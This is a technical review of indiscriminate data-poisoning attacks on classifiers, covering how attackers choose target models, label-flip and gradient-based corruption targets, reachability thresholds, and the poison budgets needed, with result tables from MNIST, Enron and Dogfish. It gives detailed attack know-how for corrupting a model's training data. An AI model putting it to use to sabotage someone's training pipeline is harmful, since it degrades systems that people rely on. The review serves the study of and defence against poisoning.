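The attacker completes all five steps without checking whether the poisoned points that the target requires would survive the victim's filter. In the experiments, the filters removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker accounted for them only when building the poisoned points. A candidate target can therefore look excellent after pruning and still be unreachable with points that pass the filter. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic might fail against more sophisticated defences.

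Having a target does help against filters that remove points the trained model fits badly. An attacker normally can't tell which points such a filter will remove, because that depends on the weights the victim learns. A target gives the attacker a good guess at those weights, so the attacker can use only poisoned points with a low loss under them. On Enron, the min-max attack without this restriction reached only 10.0% test error against such a filter at ε = 0.03. With targets, the attacks raised error from 3% to as much as 24% despite the filters.

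The procedure also uses the test set twice, to supply the points for flipping and to measure each candidate's error. This could make an attack look stronger than it would be on new data, because the target may fit the peculiarities of the points it was trained to get wrong. Koh and colleagues checked by giving the attacker only the clean training data on Enron and using it wherever the attack would have used test data:

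| Attack | Test error, test set known | Test error, test set unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling at the target | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max with a target | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| Gradient ascent on test loss, no target | 18.3% | 10.9% |

The two attacks with targets lost about 31% and 23% of their damage, measured as the increase in error above the clean 3%, while gradient ascent lost nearly half. Koh and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent overfits more because it optimises for the test points directly, whereas the other two use them mainly to construct the target. They expect an attacker with separate validation data from the same distribution to do better than one with only the training data, but slightly worse than one who knows the test set.

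## 2020 to 2021: Preferring targets with low loss on clean data

Koh and colleagues' pruning rule can leave an attacker with several candidate targets, and the attacker must run the attack with each to find the best. Suya and colleagues proposed choosing the target beforehand by taking, among those with the error the attacker wants, the one with the lowest loss on the clean training data. They derived this preference from a convergence proof for their attack.

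### A bound on the distance to the target

The attack repeatedly trains a model on the clean data and the poison added so far, then adds the feasible point where that model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. Suya and colleagues use this largest gap, D, as the distance between the current model and the target.

Write L(θ) for a model's loss summed over all the clean points, t for the target and c for the clean model. Theorem 1 states that for a convex loss with suitable regularisation, T poisoned points bring the distance down to

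D ≤ (α + L(t) − L(c)) / (T × γ)

Here α is the *regret*, explained below, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the 2018 loss threshold, also written γ). The difference L(t) − L(c) is the excess clean loss from the first section, multiplied by the number of clean points.

The argument is short without regularisation. Retraining after each poisoned point is a known strategy in online learning, where a learner always picks the model with the lowest total loss so far. The learner's regret, α, is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The target's total loss is at least as high as that best model's, so the learner's total exceeds the target's by at most α. On the clean data, the learner's loss is lower than the target's by L(t) − L(c). On each poisoned point, it is higher by the current value of D, because the attacker chose the point with the largest gap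 between the two losses. Over T rounds, the values of D therefore sum to at most α + L(t) − L(c). The smallest of them is no larger than their average, which gives the bound with γ = 1. Regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, so the bound shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds points.

Suppose two targets have the same test error, but their excess summed losses are 50 and 200. With a regret of 30 and γ = 1, the numerators are 80 and 230, so the attacker needs 800 points for the first target and 2,300 for the second to guarantee a distance of 0.1. If the regret were 1,000, the attacker would need 10,500 and 12,000 points for the same guarantee, and clean loss would hardly matter.

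The comparison also assumes that γ is the same for both targets, but γ depends on the target. When the target has larger weights than the current model, the victim's penalty on large weights makes a poisoned point less effective than its gap suggests. γ is a lower limit on the fraction of the gap that remains after this penalty. For a linear SVM whose features can take any value, Suya and colleagues show that γ is at least 1 − 2R(t), where R(t) is the penalty on the target's weights. Bounded features could make γ lower. If γ were 0.3 for the first target and 0.9 for the second, the guarantees would be about 2,670 and 2,560 points, so the second target would have a slightly lower guarantee despite having four times the excess loss.

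The proof adds the target's extra regularisation penalty, n × (R(t) − R(c)) for n clean points, to the numerator, but the theorem as stated leaves this term out, so a fairer comparison between targets would use loss plus penalty. The proof also guarantees only that the closest of the T models is within the bound, and that model may not be the last one. In the version published in 2021, Suya and colleagues require that some training set would produce the target under slightly stronger regularisation than the victim uses, which keeps γ away from zero.

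Their lower bound on the number of poisoning points also rises with a target's excess clean loss, but the bound divides that loss by the largest gap any feasible point can have. Ranking targets by clean loss alone therefore assumes that this gap is about the same for every target.

### What the targets cost

Suya and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 training images, and Dogfish, with 1,800. They used the 2018 heuristic to look for targets with test errors of 5%, 10% and 15% on MNIST-1-7 and 10%, 20% and 30% on Dogfish. The victim trained a linear SVM or a logistic regression model and did not filter the data.

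They ran their attack until the distance fell to a preset level, then ran Koh and colleagues' gradient-canceling (KKT) attack with the same target and number of poisoning points. The clean models had errors of 0.9% to 1.5%.

| Data and model | Target's error | Poisoned points | ε | Error, point-by-point attack | Error, gradient canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, SVM | 6.0% | 1,737 | 0.13 | 5.4% | 5.7% |
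| | 11.2% | 5,458 | 0.42 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| | 16.7% | 6,192 | 0.48 | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| MNIST-1-7, logistic | 5.3% | 756 | 0.06 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| | 11.0% | 2,113 | 0.16 | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| | 15.5% | 3,907 | 0.30 | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Dogfish, SVM | 10.7% | 32 | 0.02 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| | 21.7% | 89 | 0.05 | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| | 32.8% | 169 | 0.09 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
| Dogfish, logistic | 11.0% | 62 | 0.03 | 11.0% | 1.2% |
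| | 20.5% | 120 | 0.07 | 19.3% | 0.5% |
| | 32.7% | 181 | 0.10 | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The two attacks did about equally well against SVMs, but gradient canceling almost entirely failed against logistic regression. Suya and colleagues explain that the attack's optimisation problem is no longer convex for logistic regression and is very hard to solve. A target that looks unreachable with one attack may therefore be reachable with another.

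The attacks on MNIST-1-7 needed a lot of poison. Even the SVM target that needed the least took more than four times the ε of 0.03 used in the 2018 Enron experiments. Reaching the three SVM error levels by adding label-flipped points took even more, at 6,510, 8,648 and 10,825 points. Dogfish needed far less poison, but the point counts are not directly comparable because the stopping distances there were 2.0 for the SVM and 1.0 for logistic regression, compared with 0.1 on MNIST-1-7.

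Suya and colleagues also computed a lower bound on the number of poisoning points needed to produce each SVM their attack had produced. The bounds were between 47% and 79% of the number they had used, so a better attack could at most have roughly halved the number of points for those models. They note in their conference slides that the attack may be inefficient or the computed bound may be too low.

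On the MNIST-1-7 SVM, moving from the target with 6.0% error to the one with 11.2% more than tripled the number of poisoning points, while moving from 11.2% to 16.7% raised it by only 13%. The targets' summed clean losses were 2,255, 4,941 and 5,428, so the number of points rose more in line with clean loss than with error.

### Lower clean loss at a similar error

To test the preference for low clean loss directly, Suya and colleagues changed how they generated targets. Their version of the 2018 heuristic flips the labels of the training points with the highest loss under the clean model. They changed it by repeatedly updating the model used to pick these points. They give no update schedule and don't explain why this lowers the target's clean loss. A plausible reason is that the boundary, as it moves, comes close to points that the clean model fitted well, which the target can then misclassify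 with little extra loss.

They generated three new SVM targets for MNIST-1-7 and counted the points needed to get within a distance of 0.1 of each:

| Error aimed for | Method | Target's error | Summed clean loss | Poisoned points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 6.0% | 2,255 | 2,170 |
| | Updated | 5.1% | 1,767 | 1,340 |
| 10% | Original | 11.2% | 4,941 | 5,810 |
| | Updated | 11.1% | 3,233 | 2,432 |
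| 15% | Original | 16.7% | 5,428 | 6,762 |
| | Updated | 15.5% | 4,642 | 3,206 |

The middle pair best isolates the effect of clean loss because its two targets have almost equal error. The updated target had 35% lower clean loss and needed 58% fewer poisoning points. In the other two pairs, the updated target's error was also about one percentage point lower, which may account for part of the reduction in points.

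The original targets needed more points here than in the main experiments, where the same three targets and stopping distance required 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points. Suya and colleagues do not explain the difference. Compared with those lower counts, the updated targets still needed 23%, 55% and 48% fewer points, though the reduction for the easiest target is modest.

Clean loss predicts whether an updated target needs fewer poisoning points better than it predicts how many fewer. In the 15% pair, the updated target had only 14% less clean loss but needed 53% fewer points. The updated target with 15.5% error had only 6% less clean loss than the original with 11.2% error, yet it needed 45% fewer points and would cause more damage. Something besides clean loss must have reduced the number of points the updated targets needed. Differences in weight size or in the largest feasible gap could both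 do this, but Suya and colleagues report neither for these targets.

### Aiming higher than the goal

An attacker who wants 10% error need not choose a target with 10% error. Suya and colleagues observed that targets with low clean loss and *more* error than the attacker needs often achieve the goal with fewer points. They used their updated method to make a target with about 15% error, then stopped the attack at fixed budgets. The table sets the result beside the main experiments' attacks on the original targets, all against the MNIST-1-7 SVM:

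| Target | Poisoned points | Victim's error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, aimed at 10% | 2,183 | 7.9% |
| | 3,275 | 9.1% |
| | 5,458 | 9.8% |
| Original, aimed at 15% | 2,477 | 1.9% |
| | 3,715 | 2.7% |
| | 6,192 | 14.1% |
| Updated, aimed at 15% | 1,951 | 11.4% |
| | 3,902 | 15.7% |

With the updated 15% target, the attacker raised the victim's error above 10% using 1,951 points, while the original 10% target had not done so after 5,458. Aiming for a higher error did not help unless the target also had low loss on clean data. With the original 15% target, the victim's error was only 2.7% after 3,715 points, and most of the damage came in the last two fifths of the attack.

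Theorem 1 does not cover this behaviour because it bounds the distance to the target, not the error along the way. An attacker with a fixed budget cares more about the damage done when the budget runs out, so the number of points needed to get close to a target can be a misleading measure of how good the target is.

The updated target also outperformed attacks without a target. At ε = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, it led to errors of 3.8%, 11.4% and 15.7%, compared with 3.0%, 6.1% and 7.1% for the min-max attack. For this comparison, Suya and colleagues removed the parts of the min-max attack meant to evade filters and forced its points into the valid pixel range. The advantage was small at ε = 0.05, where the choice of target had less effect.

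### When the lowest clean loss is the wrong choice

The feasible set can reverse a ranking of targets by clean loss. In the 100-point example, the target (0.5, −0.5) misclassifies the five near points at (1, 2) and has an average clean loss of 0.075. The target (0.5, 0.25) misclassifies the five far points at (1, −6) and has an average clean loss of 0.10. Both have 5% error, so an attacker who minimises clean loss at a fixed error would pick the first.

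Now suppose the attacker can add only points labelled +1 whose second feature is zero or more. No number of such points will make the victim learn (0.5, −0.5). At those weights, the near points push the second weight up, and no other clean point pushes it down. The poisoned points can't push it down either, because a point labelled +1 lowers that weight only if its second feature is negative. The attacker can still reach the target with the higher clean loss by adding four points at (−5, 5.5), as before.

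This is consistent with Theorem 1, which applies only to targets that training on some set of permitted inputs would produce. Training only on points with non-negative second features and +1 labels could never produce a negative second weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to the first target. An attacker who compares clean losses without checking this condition could easily choose that target.

At the other extreme, the attacker might face no limit on the features. Suya and colleagues point out that if the gap between the two models' losses has no upper limit, their lower bound on the number of poisoning points falls to zero, and a few points, possibly just one, may be enough. Clean loss is then of very little use for predicting how many points a target requires. It is most useful for comparing targets with similar weight sizes and similar largest loss gaps.

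Work on *subpopulation* attacks, which aim to make the victim misclassify one chosen group of inputs, also supports choosing targets with low clean loss. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* generates many candidate targets by flipping labels, keeps those that misclassify the whole group, and uses the one with the lowest clean loss. In a two-dimensional illustration, an attack with a poor target wastes poisoning points on reproducing the target's behaviour in parts of the data unrelated to the goal. On synthetic data, the difference in loss between the target and the clean model correlated strongly with the number of poisoning points needed.

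That correlation is limited evidence for the rule because it compares attacks on different groups, each with its own target, so it mainly shows that some groups are harder to attack than others. The pairs of MNIST-1-7 targets are a more direct test because the goal stays the same while the target changes, but there are only three pairs, all for one type of model on one dataset. Suya and colleagues list the lack of a principled way to generate targets as a limitation in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*.

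The theory also requires a convex loss. Suya and colleagues tried their attack on a three-layer neural network, to make it misclassify handwritten 1s. The largest loss gap appeared to converge, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than two percentage points, even at an ε of 0.55. The attack worked only after they restricted the poisoned points to real images of the other digit, labelled as 1s.

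## 2020 to 2023: Targets made by corrupting a network's weights

Training on label-flipped data gives usable targets for linear models, but Lu and colleagues found it much less effective for neural networks. In 2023 they instead made targets by *parameter corruption*, which changes a trained model's weights directly to make it fail. Because this method needs no poisoned data, it can produce models far worse than poisoning attacks had produced, but there may be no poisoned dataset that would lead a victim to learn them.

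### One step towards higher loss

The method comes from *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, in which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much harm a small change to a trained network's weights can do. They were concerned with problems like faulty hardware and low-precision storage, and wanted to train networks that resist such changes. They did not propose the corrupted networks as targets for poisoning.

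Their method uses the gradient of the loss at the trained weights. A small change to the weights raises the loss by roughly the *inner product* of the change and the gradient (the sum of the products of their matching entries). If the limit is on the overall length of the change, a change pointing along the gradient makes this product largest. If the limit applies to each weight separately, the best change moves every weight by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Either way, the attacker computes the gradient once and takes a single step as large as the limit allows. Lu and colleagues call this *gradient-based parameter corruption*, or GradPC.

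A random change of the same size should do much less harm, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. For a network with a million weights, the formula that Sun and colleagues derive puts the average alignment at about 0.0008, where 1 means the same direction. They compared the two kinds of change on a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, with the same limit on every weight:

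| Change to each weight | ImageNet accuracy, random | ImageNet accuracy, gradient | CIFAR-10 accuracy, random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | Unchanged | 62.2% | Unchanged | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | Unchanged | 22.2% | Unchanged | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |

The lowest figures, 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10, match random guessing. Adjusting just the 100 weights with the largest gradients in the ImageNet network by 1 each also cut accuracy to 0.1%, while changing 100 random weights by the same amount had no visible effect. Some networks were much less affected. When Sun and colleagues moved every weight of a language model by 0.01 along the gradient, its log perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose only from 4.25 to 4.52.

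### How far the weights move

Sun and colleagues limit the absolute size of the change. Lu and colleagues limit ε_w, the size of the change divided by the size of the clean model's weights. At ε_w = 1, the change is as large as the clean weights.

They compared GradPC with TGDA (total gradient descent ascent), their own 2022 attack on the bilevel problem. TGDA adds poisoned data at ε = 0.03, and they measured how far the victim's weights moved as a result. The three models classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, and the last three columns give damage in percentage points:

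| Model | Clean accuracy | ε_w after TGDA | Damage, TGDA | Damage, GradPC at ε_w = 0.5 | Damage, GradPC at ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.45 | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.55 | 1.50 | 21.53 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.74 | 1.11 | 25.89 | 86.15 |

(For the two networks at ε_w = 0.5, Lu and colleagues print 20.03 and 24.78. They seem to have subtracted from the accuracy after TGDA instead of the clean accuracy, which gives the figures in the table.)

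For logistic regression, TGDA moved the weights more than twice as far as GradPC but did about a twenty-fifth of the damage. This can happen because the direction of a change to the weights matters far more than its length. In a two-class linear model, for example, multiplying all the weights by 3.45 gives an ε_w of 2.45 and changes no prediction. Multiplying them by −0.01 gives an ε_w of only 1.01 but makes the model misclassify every point it used to get right.

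But the gradient isn't the only harmful direction. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues compare GradPC with random corruption at three values of ε_w. At 0.01, neither did more than half a point of damage. The results at the larger values don't follow the pattern that Sun and colleagues found:

| Model | Random, ε_w = 0.1 | GradPC, ε_w = 0.1 | Random, ε_w = 1 | GradPC, ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
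| Logistic regression | 11.11 | 2.63 | 67.69 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 15.37 | 0.99 | 65.27 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 27.13 | 0.44 | 79.87 | 86.15 |

At ε_w = 0.1, random changes did several times more damage than GradPC, and at ε_w = 1 they did almost as much as GradPC. This may be because the gradient of a well-trained model is close to zero, so it predicts the loss only very near the starting point. Further out, the curvature of the loss matters more, and the gradient may point along a fairly flat direction.

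The comparison with TGDA therefore reveals more about TGDA than about GradPC. Almost any large change to these models' weights ruins them, but a model trained on poisoned data still has to fit the clean data, so its weights move in directions that do little harm. These figures also describe only the corrupted models, so an attacker still has to find out how much poison is needed to produce each one.

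GradPC looks like a poor method by that standard. It raises the clean loss as much as it can for a given change in the weights, and under the bound in the first section, a target with a higher clean loss needs more poison at a fixed distance.

### Deriving the threshold

Lu and colleagues estimate how much poison a target needs by computing the reachability threshold τ. They get τ by comparing the target with slightly larger or smaller copies of itself.

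Take a two-class logistic regression without regularisation. If we multiply the target's weights by k, a point with margin m gets a margin of km and a loss of log(1 + exp(−km)). At k = 1, this loss changes with k at the rate

−m / (1 + exp(m))

The rate is positive for a misclassified point, so shrinking the target's weights lowers the loss on that point. Let s be the average rate over the clean data. Since s equals the inner product of the target's weights and the gradient of the average clean-data loss at those weights, the attacker can compute it without training a model.

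If s is positive, the clean data pulls the victim towards a smaller copy of the target. The poisoned points have to pull back equally hard, or the target can't be a stationary point of training. This requires

s = ε × (average of m / (1 + exp(m)) over the poisoned points)

The quantity m / (1 + exp(m)) never exceeds about 0.278, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. A point with a margin near zero pulls weakly because scaling the weights hardly changes its margin. A point with a large margin also pulls weakly, because its loss is already close to zero. So s can be at most 0.278 × ε, and the threshold is

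τ ≈ 3.6 × s, or 0 if s is negative

The same argument works for the hinge loss, where the limit is 1 instead of 0.278. In the 100-point example from the first section, it gives thresholds of 0.05 for target N and 0.25 for target F. These correspond to the 5 and 25 poisoned points we found there by shrinking the weights a little.

If feature values are unbounded, τ is also sufficient for a two-class linear model. The limit of 0.278 applies only to the part of the gradient along the target's direction. The attacker can move a poisoned point at right angles to that direction without changing its margin. Very few points can therefore cancel the rest of the gradient if they lie far enough out, and all the poisoned points can share one location.

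Lu and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with two features, made by copying each of four points 50 times with a little noise. They tried a range of targets with 0% accuracy. Their attack reduced the victim's accuracy from 100% to 0% only when ε was at least τ. The predictions were less exact on data with more features, and they attribute this mostly to the difficulty of optimising the poisoned points.

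Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Its loss doesn't limit how much a single point can influence the fit, so an attacker who can use features of any size can reach any target with any positive ε. With a smaller ε, the poisoned points have to lie further from the clean data.

### Shrinking the target

Because τ depends on the size of the weights, two targets with identical predictions can have very different thresholds. Suppose a target gives every clean point a margin of −1, so its error is 100%. Each point contributes 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731 to the average s, and τ is 0.731 / 0.278, or about 2.63. Dividing all the weights by ten changes every margin to −0.1. The error is still 100%, but s falls to 0.0525 and τ to about 0.19.

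But a poisoned point must lie ten times as far out to get the best margin of 1.28 under the smaller target. If the feasible set allows margins of at most 2 under the original target, it allows at most 0.2 under the smaller one, which is a tenth the size. A poisoned point can then pull back by at most 0.2 / (1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.090, so the attacker needs an ε of at least 0.0525 / 0.090, or about 0.58.

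| Size of target | Margin of clean points | Test error | τ, unlimited features | Lowest possible ε with the limit on margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 100% | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| One tenth | −0.1 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| One hundredth | −0.01 | 100% | 0.018 | 0.51 |

With the limit, the requirement stays above 0.5 no matter how much the target is shrunk. At very small margins, every point's loss has nearly the same slope, so a poisoned point with twice the margin of a clean point can offset only two clean points.

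Without the limit on features, τ falls towards zero as the target's weights shrink, whatever the target predicts. An attacker with unlimited features could therefore make a linear victim predict almost anything with a tiny amount of poison, by choosing a target with small enough weights. The threshold is an obstacle for a target of fixed size, but it doesn't bound the damage in general.

A target can have a high threshold even if it does no damage. Lu and colleagues give an example with three training points, where the clean model's weights are (0, 0.69). Doubling the weights changes no prediction, but the doubled model has a τ of 0.67. At ε = 0.52, their attack could not reach this target at any step size they tried. After they divided the target's weights by 1.1, τ was about 0.51, and the attack succeeded immediately.

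### More classes and deeper models

With more than two classes, a poisoned point can counteract the clean data more strongly. The limit of 0.278 rises to about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200, which lowers the threshold by factors of about 4 and 11. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class value for all their models because they found it a much better indication of what their attack could achieve. For models with more than two classes, their reported τ is therefore a rule of thumb, and the proven minimum is much lower.

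For a neural network, they apply the calculation to the last layer, which is a linear model of the features the earlier layers compute. Meeting even the lower, proven threshold is then necessary but not sufficient, because the gradients of the earlier layers must also cancel, and there may be no permitted image that produces the last-layer features the attacker needs. Even if every gradient cancels, training from a fresh start may lead to different weights.

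### What the attack did

Lu and colleagues build the poisoned points with *gradient canceling*, a refinement of a similar attack by Koh and colleagues. It starts with a random sample of clean training points, keeps their labels, and adjusts their features by gradient descent to make the combined gradient of the clean and poisoned data at the target as small as possible. The attack doesn't retrain the victim, so it is practical for deep networks.

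Lu and colleagues tested it on five models. Three were the MNIST models above, with GradPC targets at ε_w = 1 for logistic regression and 0.5 for the two networks. The others were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. After each attack, they trained the victim from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The table gives damage in percentage points, and the proven minimum comes from their formula for more than two classes:

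| Model | Target's damage | Reported τ | Proven minimum ε | Damage at ε = 0.03 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 1 | At ε = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network | 21.53 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network | 25.89 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
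| ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At ε = τ, the damage to the victim models was between 88% and 98% of the target's. But these budgets are enormous. A τ of 2.48 means adding about five poisoned images for every two clean ones.

The results at ε = 0.03 are more relevant to a real attacker. TGDA did 1.1 to 5.5 points of damage to these models with the same budget, and *gradient matching*, an attack first designed for targeted poisoning, did 2.0 to 6.0 points. Gradient canceling with a GradPC target did at least twice as much damage as either attack on every model, and about seven times as much as gradient matching on logistic regression.

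The threshold τ predicted damage poorly at this budget. The convolutional network had the lowest τ of the five, but its victim showed only 37% of the target's damage, compared with 63% for the ResNet-18, which had a higher τ.

### Damage from an unreached target

The logistic regression lost 22.97 points at ε = 0.03, although the reported τ for its target was 1.15 and the proven minimum was 0.29. At ε = 0.1, still well below both values, the victim's drop was 90% of the target's.

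This is possible because damage depends only on the victim's predictions, and the threshold applies to matching the target's exact weights. In the two-class case, an attacker with an ε of 0.03 and a τ of 1.15 can offset at most about 3% of the pull towards smaller weights, but shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes no prediction. Poisoned points far enough out can still cancel the rest of the gradient, which would turn the victim away from the target's direction. The victim can therefore end up with much smaller weights than the target and still make many of the same mistakes.

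Lu and colleagues' experiment with halved targets fits this explanation. They divided the MNIST targets' weights by two and repeated the attacks:

| Model | Target | Reported τ | Damage at ε = 0.03 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| | Halved | 0.54 | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |
| Three-layer network | Original | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
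| | Halved | 1.41 | 9.29 | 11.01 | 15.33 |
| Convolutional network | Original | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | Halved | 0.42 | 12.03 | 21.55 | 24.56 |

Halving the target nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression at ε = 0.03 and increased the damage in every other case. At ε = 1, the damage to logistic regression exceeded the 70.87 points that the target itself would cause, so the victim can't have learned the halved target exactly, even though ε was well above the reported τ.

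Lu and colleagues narrowed their claims about the threshold after peer review. In an early version of their paper, they said that poisoning becomes effective only above the threshold. In the published abstract, they say that attacks can achieve certain target parameters only above it. In the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, their reply to reviewers, they acknowledge that an attacker below the threshold may still cause a similar drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues had already observed that attacks with ambitious targets could do damage without reaching them.

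### Keeping the points within the data's range

The results so far come from poisoned points whose features could go beyond the range of the clean data. On MNIST, this means pixel values that no ordinary image contains. Lu and colleagues also ran the attacks with the points clipped to the clean training data's range:

| Model | ε | Damage, unclipped | Damage, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 22.79 | 11.28 |
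| | 0.1 | 63.83 | 26.77 |
| | 1 | 67.01 | 28.99 |
| Three-layer network | 0.03 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| | 0.1 | 9.77 | 5.10 |
| | 1 | 12.05 | 6.53 |
| Convolutional network | 0.03 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| | 0.1 | 20.10 | 12.50 |
| | 1 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

(The first unclipped figure is 22.79 here and 22.97 in the main results, although every other figure matches. Two digits were probably swapped in one of the tables.)

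Clipping removed between 38% and 58% of the damage. For logistic regression with clipping, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 added only about 2 points of damage, and the total was still less than half of the target's damage. Since ten times as much poison made so little difference, the restricted range of the poison points was probably a bigger obstacle than their number. The calculation of τ assumes unlimited features, so it doesn't account for this restriction.

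Filters also find points outside the normal range more easily. Lu and colleagues tested Sever, a defence that removes training points with unusual gradients. On logistic regression at ε = 0.03, Sever reduced the damage from the unclipped attack to 12.81 points and from the clipped attack to 9.66. Without Sever, the clipped attack did half as much damage as the unclipped one, but Sever reduced its damage much less. The clipped attack still did more damage than TGDA.

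### Choosing among corrupted models

A larger ε_w generally gives a more damaging target but also a higher τ. Lu and colleagues showed the effect of a higher τ on MNIST by fixing ε at 1 and aiming at GradPC targets with different values of ε_w. When a target's τ was above 1, the combined gradient stopped falling before it reached zero.

In an appendix on selecting targets, they propose four steps:

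1. Make a series of GradPC targets with different values of ε_w.
2. Compute τ for each, and discard those with a τ above the available ε.
3. Run gradient canceling on the rest with ε close to τ, and keep those for which its objective (half the squared length of the combined gradient) falls below a tenth of its starting value.
4. Among those left, take the target that lowers accuracy most on validation data.

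At ε = 0.03, step 2 would have ruled out all five targets used in the main experiments, even though attacks with those targets did far more damage at that budget than TGDA or gradient matching. The procedure selects targets that the victim can learn almost exactly, which an attacker who only wants high error doesn't need. Such an attacker could instead run the attack with several candidates, including smaller copies of each, and compare the victims' errors on validation data.

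Lu and colleagues also used gradient canceling with targets from other sources, which helps to separate the effect of the target from that of the attack. In one experiment, they took the models that victims had learned from TGDA's poisoned data at ε = 1 and used them as targets:

| Model | Source of target | Target's damage | Reported τ | Damage at ε = 0.03 | Damage at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
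| Logistic regression | TGDA | 8.97 | 2.33 | 2.66 | 5.53 |
| | GradPC | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network | TGDA | 5.49 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 4.99 |
| | GradPC | 21.53 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network | TGDA | 4.76 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 4.68 |
| | GradPC | 25.89 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 23.80 |

With TGDA's targets, gradient canceling did slightly less damage at ε = 0.03 than TGDA itself. Its advantage in the main experiments therefore came mostly from the GradPC targets. For both networks, an attacker who picked the target with the lower τ would have chosen TGDA's, which led to less damage at both budgets.

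The TGDA target for logistic regression also shows that the reported τ isn't a hard limit. Its reported τ was 2.33, but a victim had already learned that model at ε = 1. This is consistent with the proven minimum for ten classes, which is about 0.59.

For MNIST-1-7, Lu and colleagues took three label-flip targets for logistic regression from Suya and colleagues' published code. The targets' thresholds τ were 0.070, 0.171 and 0.312, with no adjustment for extra classes because the problem has only two. Suya and colleagues' attack had used ε of 0.058, 0.162 and 0.300, slightly below τ because it stopped just short of each target. With those budgets, gradient canceling did 3.8, 8.8 and 12.1 points of damage, almost the same as Suya and colleagues' attack.

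They then tried a GradPC target on the same data. The target itself had 70.55 points of damage and a τ of 0.99. At ε = 0.03, gradient canceling did 23.97 points of damage with it, twice as much as with the most damaging label-flip target and a tenth of the poison. With the GradPC target, Koh and colleagues' attack did 21.95 points and Suya and colleagues' did 22.56, so the advantage didn't depend on which method built the poisoned points. Some of the advantage may have come from points outside the pixel range, since clipping halved the damage to logistic regression on the full MNIST data at this budget.

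The GradPC target's error on MNIST-1-7 is about 71%, and at ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the victim's error to about 67%. A user could reverse the victim's predictions, as with some of the 2012 label-flipping attacks. An attacker who wants a two-class victim's predictions to be useless should therefore choose a target with an error near 50%, even though GradPC can produce targets with higher error.

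## 2023 to 2026: How the data and the victim's model limit the choice

The same way of choosing targets can add 32 points to a victim's error on one dataset and 2 on another. In 2023, Suya and colleagues attacked linear SVMs and logistic regression models on seven datasets at ε = 0.03, with no filter. They made targets with the updated label-flipping method from their earlier work, aiming for errors between 5% and 70%. They used these targets in Koh and colleagues' 2018 KKT attack, the point-by-point attack and the improved min-max attack, and also ran gradient ascent on test loss, which needs no target. The table gives the rise in error from the best attack on each dataset, in percentage points:

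| Dataset | Clean error, SVM | Rise, SVM | Rise, logistic | Sep/SD, SVM | Sep/Size, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
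| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Adult contains census records, and the model predicts whether a person's income is high. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails nearest the clean SVM's boundary. These two datasets show that clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Adult has the highest clean error but one of the smallest rises in error, while Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest rise.

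The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, which suggests that the data matters more than how the attacker builds the poisoned points. The similarity is weaker evidence about the choice of target model, because three of the attacks used target models generated by the same method. A very different target might still do more damage on the datasets that look robust.

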